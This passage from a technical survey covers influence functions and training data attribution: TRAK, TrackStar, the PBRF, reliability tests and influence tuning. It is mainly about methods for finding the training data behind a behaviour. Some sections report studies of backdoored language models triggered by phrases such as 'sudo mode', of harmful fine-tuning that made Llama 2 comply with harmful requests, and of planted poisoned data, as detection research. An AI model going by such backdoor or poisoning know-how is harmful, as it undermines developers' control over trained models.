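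The method in *TRAK* (2023) treats the network as a logistic regression whose input features are its own gradients. Users train one or more models, compute a gradient for each example, project it and combine the results. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the scores of all training examples for a probing example z′ as

φ(z′)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

Here φ(z′) is the projected gradient of the probing example, Φ contains those of the training examples, and Q gives more weight to examples that the model fits poorly. The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian. TRAK drops the p(1 − p) weighting that logistic regression would put into this matrix, where p is now the predicted probability, and a denominator that corresponds to the leverage correction. Its developers found that neither improved the predictions. The projection accounts for a large part of the computation. For a model with 300 million weights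 and k = 1,024, the random matrix would occupy more than a terabyte, so the software generates its entries as needed instead of storing them.

TrackStar applies projection to pretraining data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports its use with an 8-billion-parameter model and 365 million passages of web text. TrackStar first stores an index of projected gradients, then estimates the curvature in a single pass. Sindlinger and colleagues describe this estimate as the average products between entries of the projected gradients, calculated in separate blocks from both training examples and queries. TrackStar also normalises the corrected gradients, as RelatIF does. A new query needs only its own gradient and a dot product with every entry in the index, so TrackStar does not need to preselect texts by their wording.

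Stronger compression saves storage but loses detail. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested LoGra, a related method that combines projection with a K-FAC correction. They compared its predictions with the losses of models fine-tuned on different subsets of data. LoGra's average score was 18.45 with 18,432 numbers per example and 13.78 with 1,152. Indexing 365 million passages at the larger size would require storing 6.7 trillion numbers. Their own method, AirRep, trains a text encoder to predict the fine-tuning results, and it scored 26.23 with 384 numbers per example. However, AirRep first requires thousands of small fine-tuning runs to produce its training data, and the comparison comes from its developers.

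### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation does not require training to have reached a minimum. It treats training as a long calculation and differentiates every step. If example z has a small extra weight ε throughout a run of gradient descent, the effect on the parameters develops as

dθₜ₊₁/dε = (I − ηHₜ) dθₜ/dε − η ∇L(z, θₜ)

The last term is the direct effect of z on the parameters at this step. The factor multiplying dθₜ/dε describes how the step changes the combined effect of z from all earlier steps, and Hₜ is the Hessian at step t.

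Suppose training on the four points continues from the minimum with η = 0.2, and (2, 5) receives the extra weight from then on. The derivative is 0.72 after one step, 1.08 after two and 1.26 after three, and it approaches 1.44, the value from the influence formula. The formula thus gives the limit of the derivative as training continues near a minimum. The factor I − ηH is 0.5 here, so ten steps reduce the effect of the extra weight at any single step to about a thousandth of its size. TracIn lacks this factor, which is why it counted the early help from (2, 5) in full.

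SOURCE (Bae et al., 2024) approximates this calculation. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs a few checkpoints and an EK-FAC approximation for each segment. MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates the actual run step by step. Working backwards from a target, it computes the influence of every training example on that target at once, but it has to go through the whole run again for each new target. Sindlinger and colleagues consider both methods closer in aim to leave-one-out retraining than the ones they tested, but excluded them from their tests because they scale poorly to many queries.

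### Sampling near the trained parameters

Bayesian influence functions replace the single set of trained parameters with a probability distribution around it. Parameters with a low training loss are more likely under this distribution, and a penalty keeps them close to θ₀. Adding weight to z makes parameters that fit z well slightly more likely. Differentiating the average value of a target f with respect to that weight gives

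dE[f]/dε = −nβ Cov(f(θ), L(z, θ))

where E is the average over the distribution, *n* is the number of training examples, β controls how narrow the distribution is, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together. If f is the loss on a probing example, flipping the sign makes the influence score nβ times the covariance of the two losses.

In the four-point example, raising θ slightly above 1.6 increases the loss on (1, 1) and reduces the loss on (2, 5), so their covariance is negative, which again marks (2, 5) as harmful. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, a narrow distribution gives the same result as the ordinary formula, and the penalty acts as damping.

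A sampler takes many small training steps with added noise and records the losses of the relevant examples. It doesn't need to compute per-example gradients, invert a Hessian, or assume that the layers are independent. But it must evaluate every example at each sampled set of parameters, which takes a lot of computation, and a small number of samples gives a noisy estimate of the covariance between losses.

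### Which layers and which data to use

Many researchers save time by computing influence from only some of a model's layers. Earlier work recommended the first layers, which turn words into numbers, because the gradients of different examples cancel out less there. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute this. They added noise to the training data of eight language tasks, scored the examples with separate groups of layers, removed the worst-scoring 30% and retrained the models, which ranged from RoBERTa-Large to Mistral 7B. The amount of cancellation did not reliably show which layers to use, and the middle attention layers gave better scores.

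Influence scores are usually averaged over layers and probing examples, but this lets a few large values dominate and opposite values cancel. Alternative methods rank the training data separately for each layer and probing example, then add up the ranks or count votes for the most harmful examples. These methods often led to higher accuracy after the harmful examples were removed.

Bao and colleagues, however, traced facts to pretraining text and found that MLP layers contributed proportionally more than attention layers. The two results come from different tasks, and neither shows which layer is best for learned biases in general. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread roughly evenly across the network on average, with more abstract relationships in the middle layers and more literal ones at both ends. Using only the last layer may therefore miss the texts that matter most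 for a broad behaviour.

The Hessian can also be estimated from a subset of the data. In *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, Koh, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue that random samples vary too much for LiSSA to be reliable. They instead drew examples for each class according to the model's predicted probabilities. In a test that removed one class from an image classifier, 900 examples chosen this way did as well as 1,300 random ones, with 17% less computing time and 22% less memory. The advantage shrank as the samples grew.

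| Method | Treatment of curvature | Main cost | Checkpoints from during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA or conjugate gradients | Damped Hessian, through products with vectors | A new iterative solve for each target | No |
| EK-FAC | Damped Gauss-Newton matrix, approximated layer by layer | One fit per model, then training gradients | No |
| TracIn | None | A gradient per example at each checkpoint | Yes, though many users take only the last |
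| Gradient cosine | None | One gradient per example | No |
| RelatIF | Inverse Hessian, with normalised scores | Influence scores plus a normalising term for each example | No |
| TRAK | Small matrix of projected gradients | Projecting gradients, often for several models | Optional, in place of separately trained models |
| TrackStar | Small blocks of projected gradients, with normalised scores | Building and storing an index | No |
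| SOURCE | EK-FAC for each segment of training | Several fits and sets of gradients | Yes |
| MAGIC | Exact, through every training step | A pass back through training for each target | Yes, or a run that can be replayed exactly |
| Bayesian influence functions | Implicit in the sampled losses | Many loss evaluations per example | No |

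## How far the estimates can be trusted in deep networks

Researchers have checked influence scores in three ways. The strictest check compares the size of a predicted change in loss with the change that retraining produces. A weaker one tests only whether the scores rank the training examples correctly. The third tests whether the top-ranked examples are of the right kind, for instance whether they contain harmful advice when the model has given harmful advice.

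Influence scores can be accurate by one measure and inaccurate by another. For instance, the group estimates that Koh and colleagues tested in logistic regression were often wrong in size but nearly right in order. A correct order is enough for choosing the worst 100 examples to remove, but predicting how much of a bias will remain afterwards also requires correct sizes.

### Depth, width and weight decay

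In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with the results of retraining, using networks of increasing size. They measured agreement mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two lists rank the examples in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. They began with the Iris dataset, which holds measurements of 150 flowers from three species. The networks for this task were small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian, which ruled out errors from approximating it.

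Basu and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of five units. The correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Weight decay adds curvature in every direction. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping before inverting it. Widening the layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the predicted parameter changes became especially inaccurate beyond five layers. They attribute this partly to the curvature of the loss, which rose with depth and makes a linear approximation less accurate.

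They then tested image classifiers. For a given test image, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence, removed each in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes.

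| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlation falls as the networks get deeper, and weight decay helps all of them. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet18 do better without weight decay, so it does not reliably help.

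In the small network, the correlation also varied with the test image, from 0.38 to 0.92. It was much lower for training images at the 30th percentile of influence than for those at the top, so the scores ranked the most influential images fairly well but not the many with little influence.

On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. The retraining results were themselves unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A change of that size can hide the effect of a single training image, so they suggested measuring the effect of removing groups of images instead.

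### Doubts about the retraining test

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. Curvature again rose with size, but neither width nor depth significantly affected the correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining. They attribute the earlier finding of an effect to a lack of statistical testing. However, they computed influence only for the last layer of very small networks, so their result does not show how accurate the scores are for earlier layers. On larger image classifiers, they too found that the correlation dropped sharply as the number of parameters grew.

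They suspect that the checking procedure causes part of this drop. It continues training from the existing parameters, which is supposed to approximate retraining from scratch. The test loss settled smoothly during this extra training on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left the minimum around which the influence formula is valid. The effect being measured is also far smaller in large datasets, since one example carries 1/150 of the training weight in Iris but only 1/60,000 in MNIST.

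Epifano and colleagues also object to the Spearman correlation. They show two cases where it is about 0.85, although the estimates track the true changes closely in one and deviate considerably in the other. This is a good reason not to treat a rank correlation as evidence about the sizes of the changes, but it does not make the measure unsuitable for checking their order. Epifano and colleagues conclude that poor results from a flawed test cannot prove the scores wrong, but by the same reasoning, good results from it would be weak evidence that the scores are right.

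### Five sources of disagreement

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains much of the disagreement between retraining and the influence estimate. It goes from the first to the second in five steps and measures how much the model's outputs change at each step.

Bae and colleagues began with leave-one-out retraining from the original random parameters, then started the retraining from the trained parameters instead. If the loss is bowl-shaped, both runs reach the same minimum. A deep network's loss has many minima, and gradient descent tends to end at one near its starting point, so the two runs can end at different minima. They call the resulting difference the warm-start gap.

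Bae and colleagues next added the penalty that corresponds to damping, (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², where θˢ denotes the trained parameters. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from θˢ, and its effect is called the proximity gap. The third step deals with training that stopped before reaching a minimum. Retraining such a model without one example changes it partly because the example is missing and partly because training goes on for longer. To remove the effect of the longer training, they replaced the training loss with one for which θˢ is already optimal. They call the difference this makes the non-convergence gap.

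The last two steps introduce approximations. Linearisation error comes from following a straight line instead of the true curve, as in the four-point example. Solver error occurs because LiSSA and similar methods approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

In logistic regression, all five differences were small. In neural networks, Bae and colleagues found that the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps were much larger than the two approximation errors. They tested small fully connected networks, an autoencoder, image classifiers and a two-layer language model. Non-convergence was the largest source of disagreement in the language model, which had trained for only ten epochs to avoid overfitting.

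Developers' choices affect several of these differences. In a small digit classifier, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap and weight decay reduced all five differences. More damping lowered both approximation errors but widened the proximity gap, so the calculation became more accurate but its result moved further from that of retraining. Wider networks had less linearisation error. Unlike Basu and colleagues, Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth.

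### The proximal Bregman response function

The combination of the first three steps defines the quantity that influence scores approximate in a neural network, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that would result from changing the weight of one example while keeping the model's other predictions, and its parameters, close to what they were. For an added weight ε on example z, it is the θ that minimises

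(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(oᵢ(θ), oᵢ(θˢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here oᵢ(θ) is the model's output on training example i, and removal again means ε = −1/n. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far an output has moved from its old value oˢ. With ℓᵢ(o) as the loss on example i for output o, it is

Dᵢ(o, oˢ) = ℓᵢ(o) − ℓᵢ(oˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(oˢ)ᵀ(o − oˢ)

The Bregman divergence measures how far the loss lies above its tangent at the old output. It is zero when the output has not changed and cannot be negative if the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy are. For these two losses, minimising the divergence amounts to training on the model's own old predictions instead of the real labels.

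Suppose training on the four points (1, 1), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 5) stopped early at θ = 1.5, short of the minimum at 1.6. Retraining to convergence without (2, 5) gives θ = 1. The PBRF replaces the four labels with the model's predictions, 1.5, 3, 1.5 and 3, which θ = 1.5 fits perfectly. It then subtracts a quarter of the loss on (2, 5), using the real label, which moves the minimum to about 0.83 without damping. The PBRF and retraining therefore disagree even in this simple model, though both would give 1 if training had reached 1.6.

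Differentiating the PBRF at ε = 0 gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is the formula that Grosse and colleagues approximated with EK-FAC. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out, the formula is the exact derivative of the PBRF, even though it only approximates the classical influence function. It does not require a unique minimum or a model trained to convergence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise presents the PBRF as a way around the unrealistic assumptions of the original formulation, which it describes as performing poorly in practice.

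The Bregman term also gives the inverse matrix a practical meaning. The term heavily penalises parameter changes that would disturb the outputs on many training examples, so those changes contribute little to the score. *Steering by Influence* describes this as favouring concept-specific influence over changes that disturb the model broadly.

Bae and colleagues tested whether the estimates follow this quantity. They removed random images from a training set containing a tenth of MNIST and compared the predicted changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table lists the Spearman correlations.

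| Network | Retraining from the original start | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

In Bae and colleagues' tests, influence scores had almost no relation to the results of retraining from the original initial weights, but most followed the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) closely. Basu and colleagues reported better agreement with retraining, but they tested the training images with the highest scores, whereas most randomly chosen images have hardly any effect. Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples per network, so the correlation for each network is imprecise.

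Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not inherently fragile and propose the PBRF as the standard for judging them. It is useful for comparing approximations of the Hessian, because it isolates the errors that a better algorithm could reduce. But they constructed the PBRF to match the influence formula, so an estimate can agree with it and still mispredict the effect of removing an example and retraining.

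Someone who plans to delete data and retrain from scratch should therefore use the scores to choose candidates for deletion, then measure the effect by retraining without those examples. Bae and colleagues note that the scores don't need to match retraining exactly to find mislabelled examples. The PBRF is more relevant to a small change to an existing model, since it starts from the trained parameters and stays close to them.

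### Randomness between training runs

Training twice on the same data can produce different models, because the runs may start from different random parameters or process the examples in a different order. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small digit classifier twice, swapping only the order of two images. An image received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Across several runs with shuffled data, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each selected inconsistent sets of influential examples.

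Variation between training runs limits the usefulness of even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out retraining. If the loss on a probing example varies by 0.1 between runs on identical data, a change of 0.01 after a single retraining run can't be attributed to the removed example. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise but can hide differences that matter. Panda and colleagues imagine two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average gain is the same, but a developer who trains only once would prefer to remove the first, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would prefer to remove the second.

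*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the distribution of a model's outputs over training runs depends on the data. This can reveal examples that change the distribution drastically, even if they don't change its mean. The paper also shows that influence functions arise in this setting as a limit of unrolled differentiation, without assuming a convex loss. This gives influence functions a better foundation for deep networks, but the outcome of any single retraining run remains uncertain.

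Panda and colleagues frame influence as a hypothesis test. They compare the results of training runs that include a set of examples with the results of runs that exclude it. The set is influential if someone who sees only a result can tell which kind of run it came from. That person can make two kinds of mistake, a false alarm or a missed removal, and the set's influence is greater the lower both error rates can be at once.

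Because training consists of many similar steps, a version of the central limit theorem reduces this comparison to one number, μ. It is the distance between two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one for each kind of run. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a test would detect the removal in about 26% of cases if μ = 1 and about 91% if μ = 3. The sign of μ shows the direction of the effect.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs. The f-INE algorithm estimates it from a single run by comparing gradient products for batches with and without the examples at each step. Successive steps are not independent, so the algorithm corrects for trends and correlations. Panda and colleagues applied it to the instruction data of the language model Llama-3.1-8B and report that it reliably detected poisoned examples planted to steer the model's opinions. In their comparison on digits,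 its selections were also much more consistent between runs than those of the older methods.

### Removing several examples together

Removing a group of examples usually has a larger effect than removing one, so the effect is easier to distinguish from the noise. But a group's effect is not the sum of its members' effects. In the fully trained four-point model, removing (2, 5) lowers θ by 0.6, and removing (2, 2) raises it by 0.4. These effects add up to −0.2, but removing both points lowers θ by 0.6, because the other points fit a slope of 1 once the outlier (2, 5) is gone, and removing (2, 2) then changes nothing.

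The influence estimates for the two points add up to −0.12. Part of the error in this total comes from the individual estimates, and part comes from adding them, which would give the wrong answer even with exact leave-one-out results. A better approximation of the Hessian cannot correct the error from adding.

Such interactions did little harm to the rankings that Koh and colleagues tested in logistic regression, but removing larger groups causes further problems in neural networks. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more of a small digit classifier's training set. The warm-start gap also grew, because a large removal changes the shape of the loss and can lead retraining to a different minimum. Sindlinger and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2024) and Patel and colleagues (2026) for the related point that leave-one-out effects tend to miss a group's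 combined effect.

A learned bias usually comes from many training examples. Summing the influence scores within groups of examples can suggest which group to remove, but the evidence from neural networks does not justify treating the sum as an estimate of how much the bias will shrink.

### Finding the right examples in fine-tuning data

In large language models, where leave-one-out retraining is impractical, most studies check whether the top-ranked examples are of the expected kind. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They tested LiSSA, DataInf (a faster approximation of the inverse Hessian) and a plain gradient product. Their baseline was representation similarity,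 which compares the model's internal activations on two texts and uses no gradients.

The training data for one task combined 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones. After fine-tuning on the 20 harmful examples alone, Llama 2 complied with 91% of further harmful requests, up from 0.24%. Adding many harmless examples barely reduced compliance, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone left the model safe. The harmful examples as a group clearly caused the change, and the task tested whether the methods would rank one of them as the most influential training example for a harmful reply.

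Another task used sets of 1,000 examples divided into classes, and a method succeeded if its top-ranked example came from the same class as the probing example. The classes were emotions, ways of transforming a sentence and kinds of arithmetic problem. The last task used backdoors, which are phrases such as "sudo mode" that trigger harmful replies from a model trained on poisoned data. Here the top-ranked example had to contain the same trigger as the probing example. The table shows the success rates for Llama 2.

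| Task | Three influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Sentence transformations | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, one trigger | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
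| Backdoors, five triggers | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

When 8% of the data was harmful, all three influence methods did worse on Llama 2 than random selection, which would succeed 8% of the time. For a request about insider trading, they ranked harmless texts about recycling paper or linear regression first. This may be partly because the formula is unnormalised, which lets examples with long gradients dominate. On Mistral, with the same share of harmful data, the methods succeeded between 10% and 21% of the time.

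Representation similarity missed many harmful examples too. Li and colleagues also counted how many of the 20 harmful examples appeared in the top 20. At 8% harmful data, representation similarity found about half of them on Llama 2 and only 16% on Mistral, where removing its top 20 would have left most of the harmful data in place.

These tests assume that examples of the same kind are the influential ones, which favours a method based on similarity. Li and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and sentence transformations, examples selected by representation similarity produced better models than those selected by influence scores. This result supports their conclusion more directly, although it measures how well the selected examples train a model for a task, not the effect of removing them.

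### Why the scores may fail in language models

Li and colleagues give three explanations. First, they argue that the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA has low rank, meaning it has curvature in only a few directions. The damped inverse Hessian is then close to I/λ, so the score reduces to a gradient product. This fits their results, in which LiSSA and the plain gradient product performed almost identically.

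Low rank alone isn't enough to make the damped inverse close to I/λ, because the curvature must also be small compared with the damping λ. In a direction with curvature 0.9 and damping 0.1, the damped inverse is 1, whereas I/λ would give 10. Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with randomly generated matrices, so it is uncertain how much of the failure comes from this effect.

Their second explanation is that fine-tuning has no clear point of convergence. The influence methods' accuracy was unstable across checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed highly accurate. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, identify a similar problem and propose a correction. They compute gradient products after each epoch, average them and subtract the score from the base model before fine-tuning. Averaging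 is meant to even out the effects of under- and overtraining, and the subtraction removes what the base model had already learned.

Wu and colleagues tested this method, called DDA, by tracing invented statements in a model's output to training examples containing the same kind of error. It reached an average AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen faulty example ranks above a randomly chosen sound one) of 91.64% and did better than TracIn, TRAK and keyword search. The result suggests that part of the failure in language models can be corrected without a better Hessian, but the test only checked whether DDA found the right kind of example and did not compare its estimates with the effects of retraining.

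The third explanation is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data moved its parameters as far as fine-tuning it on harmful data did (0.13 in both cases), but only the harmful data made it unsafe, so distance alone is a poor guide to behaviour. However, an influence score also depends on the direction of the change, because it multiplies the parameter change by the gradient of the target function. Two changes of equal length can therefore have very different scores, so the experiment does not establish that the definition of influence is at fault.

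### A controlled test with filtered training data

Sindlinger and colleagues addressed the main weakness of such tests by checking that the model had learned what it was expected to learn from the expected examples. They trained GPT-2-type models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. For each property they studied, they trained one model on the full data and another on the data without the sentences that contained that property. They considered only test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

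Four of the properties were grammatical, such as the agreement of reflexive pronouns in "The boy hurt himself" and the use of words like "anymore", which normally require a negation. The others were facts linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. With the largest dataset, the full model chose the correct sentence in 86% of the pairs testing "anymore" and similar words. Filtering lowered this by 32 points, almost to chance. It affected facts much less, lowering accuracy by 3.7 points in one corpus and 3.2 in another. This left only 52 facts in the first corpus and 261 in the second that the model had clearly learned from the removed sentences.

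The study compared K-FAC, TrackStar and a gradient product with BM25, a standard keyword search. Each method ranked about 5 million training sentences by how much more they supported the correct sentence than the incorrect one. The table shows the best influence method's result for each of the largest grammatical dataset and the two factual corpora, measured as the share of its top ten sentences that had the target property.

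| Property | Best influence method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | 51% | About the same |
| "Anymore" and similar words | 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

The comparison for facts puts keyword search at a disadvantage. When two test sentences differ only in the name of the country, subtracting their scores leaves only that name to search for. Keyword search improved substantially when it ranked sentences by their match with the correct statement alone. Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while the gradient product was consistently the weakest. Using curvature information therefore helped here, unlike in the results of Li and colleagues.

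Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, for example, but it may help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, and 19% mentioned both. This may partly reflect how the model learned, since frequent mentions of Paris can make "Paris" a likely answer without stating that it is the capital of France. Other results look more like side effects of the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." to normalisation, which gives more weight to a single name in a very short text.

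A filter that removes only sentences that openly state a fact or display a behaviour may therefore miss others that support it. Deleting everything near the top of the ranking would remove many sentences for reasons that are hard to verify. The experiment does not show which option is better, because Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences that shared a property at once and did not retrain without the top-ranked sentences. They also trained with a single random seed, so the percentages could differ in another run.

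The ranking also depended on having an incorrect sentence for comparison. For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", the correct sentence alone did not bring up the relevant training data. A developer tracing an unwanted reply may therefore need to write a closely matched acceptable reply first.

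## Influence tuning against a known spurious attribute

Influence tuning, which Han and Tsvetkov introduced in 2021, makes influence scores part of training. It applies when developers know the spurious attribute and have labelled it in the training data. The method aims to keep training examples that share the attribute with a probing example from helping the model predict that example more than other training examples of the same class do.

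### The influence loss

The method starts by drawing a probing example from the training set, such as a long sentence with the usual marker. It then draws two small groups of training examples with the same label. Group A shares the probing example's spurious attribute and group B does not, so here both groups consist of long sentences with different markers. The influence score is the gradient cosine, and the influence loss is

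J = (average score of group A − average score of group B)²

For a typical probing example, Han and Tsvetkov found a difference of 0.15 between the two groups' averages in an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT. The averages might be 0.40 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The loss is then 0.15² = 0.0225, and its gradient is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 times the gradient of the difference. If one step reduces the difference to 0.10, the loss drops to 0.01 and the multiplier to 0.2, so the correction weakens as the difference shrinks.

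This loss does not measure whether the model classifies correctly, and a step can lower it by making group B more helpful or group A less helpful. Influence tuning therefore alternates with ordinary training on the labels. For the marker task, the best setting was a tuning round after every 50 ordinary steps, in a run of about 250. Each round made five passes, and each pass drew 75 probing examples, each with five training examples per group. A round therefore used 4,125 examples, compared with 3,200 in 50 ordinary steps with batches of 64.

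Han and Tsvetkov note that adding J to the ordinary loss as a penalty might work as well. They did not try it, because methods for interpreting a model through its training data assume that the model has already had some undisturbed training.

### Why the gradient needs second derivatives

Minimising J requires the gradient of each score, and the score is itself made of gradients. Let g and g′ be the loss gradients of a training example and the probing example, and let u and u′ be the same vectors scaled to length 1. The score is c = uᵀu′, and differentiating it gives

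∇c = H_z (u′ − c u) / ‖g‖ + H_z′ (u − c u′) / ‖g′‖

Here H_z and H_z′ are the Hessians of the loss on the individual examples z and z′. The subtracted terms come from the normalisation. They remove the part of each vector that would only change a gradient's length, leaving the part that changes the angle between the two gradients.

This formula requires only Hessian-vector products, not an inverse Hessian. Each product still takes more computation than an ordinary gradient, and every pair of examples needs two.

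### Embedding tuning

Han and Tsvetkov also derived a cheaper variant by computing influence for only a few parameters. BERT turns a sentence into a vector h, the sentence embedding, and a final layer multiplies it by one row of weights per class. With W_y as the row for the correct class y, the loss is

L = −log p(y), where p(y) = exp(W_y·h) / Σₖ exp(W_k·h)

and its gradient with respect to that row is

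∇L = (p(y) − 1) h

The factor p(y) − 1 is a negative number that measures how far the model is from certainty. Scaling the gradient to length 1 removes everything about this factor except its sign, and the two minus signs cancel when two such gradients are multiplied. For two examples with the same label, the gradient cosine is therefore exactly the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings:

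c = hᵀh′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖)

The embeddings are ordinary outputs of the network, so one backward pass gives the gradient of the influence loss without second derivatives. Han and Tsvetkov call this embedding tuning. The derivation requires all examples to come from one class, because otherwise the two gradients would be with respect to different rows.

The equality holds for one row of the last layer but not for the whole network. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared embedding similarity with gradient similarity on 500 sentence pairs with Llama 2-7B, using the gradients of a small set of added weights, and found that similar input embeddings did not predict similar gradients. Those embeddings are not the final-layer vectors of a fine-tuned classifier, so the result does not contradict the derivation, but it suggests that embedding tuning and full influence tuning can push a model in different directions.

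Embedding similarity can still reveal a spurious attribute. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) used similarity-based methods to find artefacts in the training data of a language task.

### Results on sentence length

The main comparison was with adversarial training, which also uses labels for the spurious attribute. It places two classifiers on top of the same network, one to predict sentence length and the other to predict the marker. Training reverses the sign of the marker classifier's gradient before it reaches the shared network, so the network learns to make the marker hard to recover.

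All results are averages over five random seeds. The MSGS column concerns a second task, described below.

| Method | Sentence length | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.00% | 75.33% |
| Adversarial training | 78.44% | 83.41% |
| Influence tuning | 80.48% | 88.23% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.20% | 87.45% |
| Fine-tuning with the spurious attribute removed | 84.96% | – |

Removing the marker from the data raises accuracy on the sentence-length task by 8.96 points, a reasonable measure of the harm the marker does. Influence tuning recovers half of this loss, embedding tuning 69% and adversarial training 27%. The two classes overlap in length, so if the lengths followed their intended distributions exactly, even the best length rule, a cut-off at 20 words, would classify only about 89% of sentences correctly.

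The abstract of the 2021 paper calls influence tuning's improvement over adversarial training significant, but the reported significance tests compare each method only with ordinary fine-tuning. On sentence length, influence tuning's improvement over fine-tuning has a p-value of 0.003. Its lead over adversarial training is two points, or about ten of the 500 test sentences.

Han and Tsvetkov chose settings such as the learning rate using another 480 sentences, in which the marker predicted the correct label only half of the time. These include about 240 bias-conflicting sentences, more than the 150 in the training data. All the corrective methods had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the differences between them. But a developer with only biased data couldn't choose the settings this way, and one with 480 unbiased sentences might gain more by training on them.

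The tuning rounds also show the model rare examples more often. For every probing example, one of the two groups consists of bias-conflicting sentences. These sentences make up half of the training examples drawn for influence tuning but only a tenth of the data. Some of the benefit could therefore come from this extra exposure rather than from equalising influence. Comparing influence tuning with plain reweighting of the groups would help separate the two explanations, but Han and Tsvetkov did not do this.

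### Results on MSGS

MSGS, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, tests whether a language model prefers grammatical rules to superficial ones. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built it from generated sentences by pairing four grammatical features with five superficial ones. Han and Tsvetkov used one of the 20 pairs. The core attribute is whether the sentence contains an adjective, as "Lincoln was tall" does and "Lincoln was president" does not. The spurious attribute is whether "the" comes before "a". (Their illustrations of MSGS use a different feature, whether the main verb ends in "-ing".)

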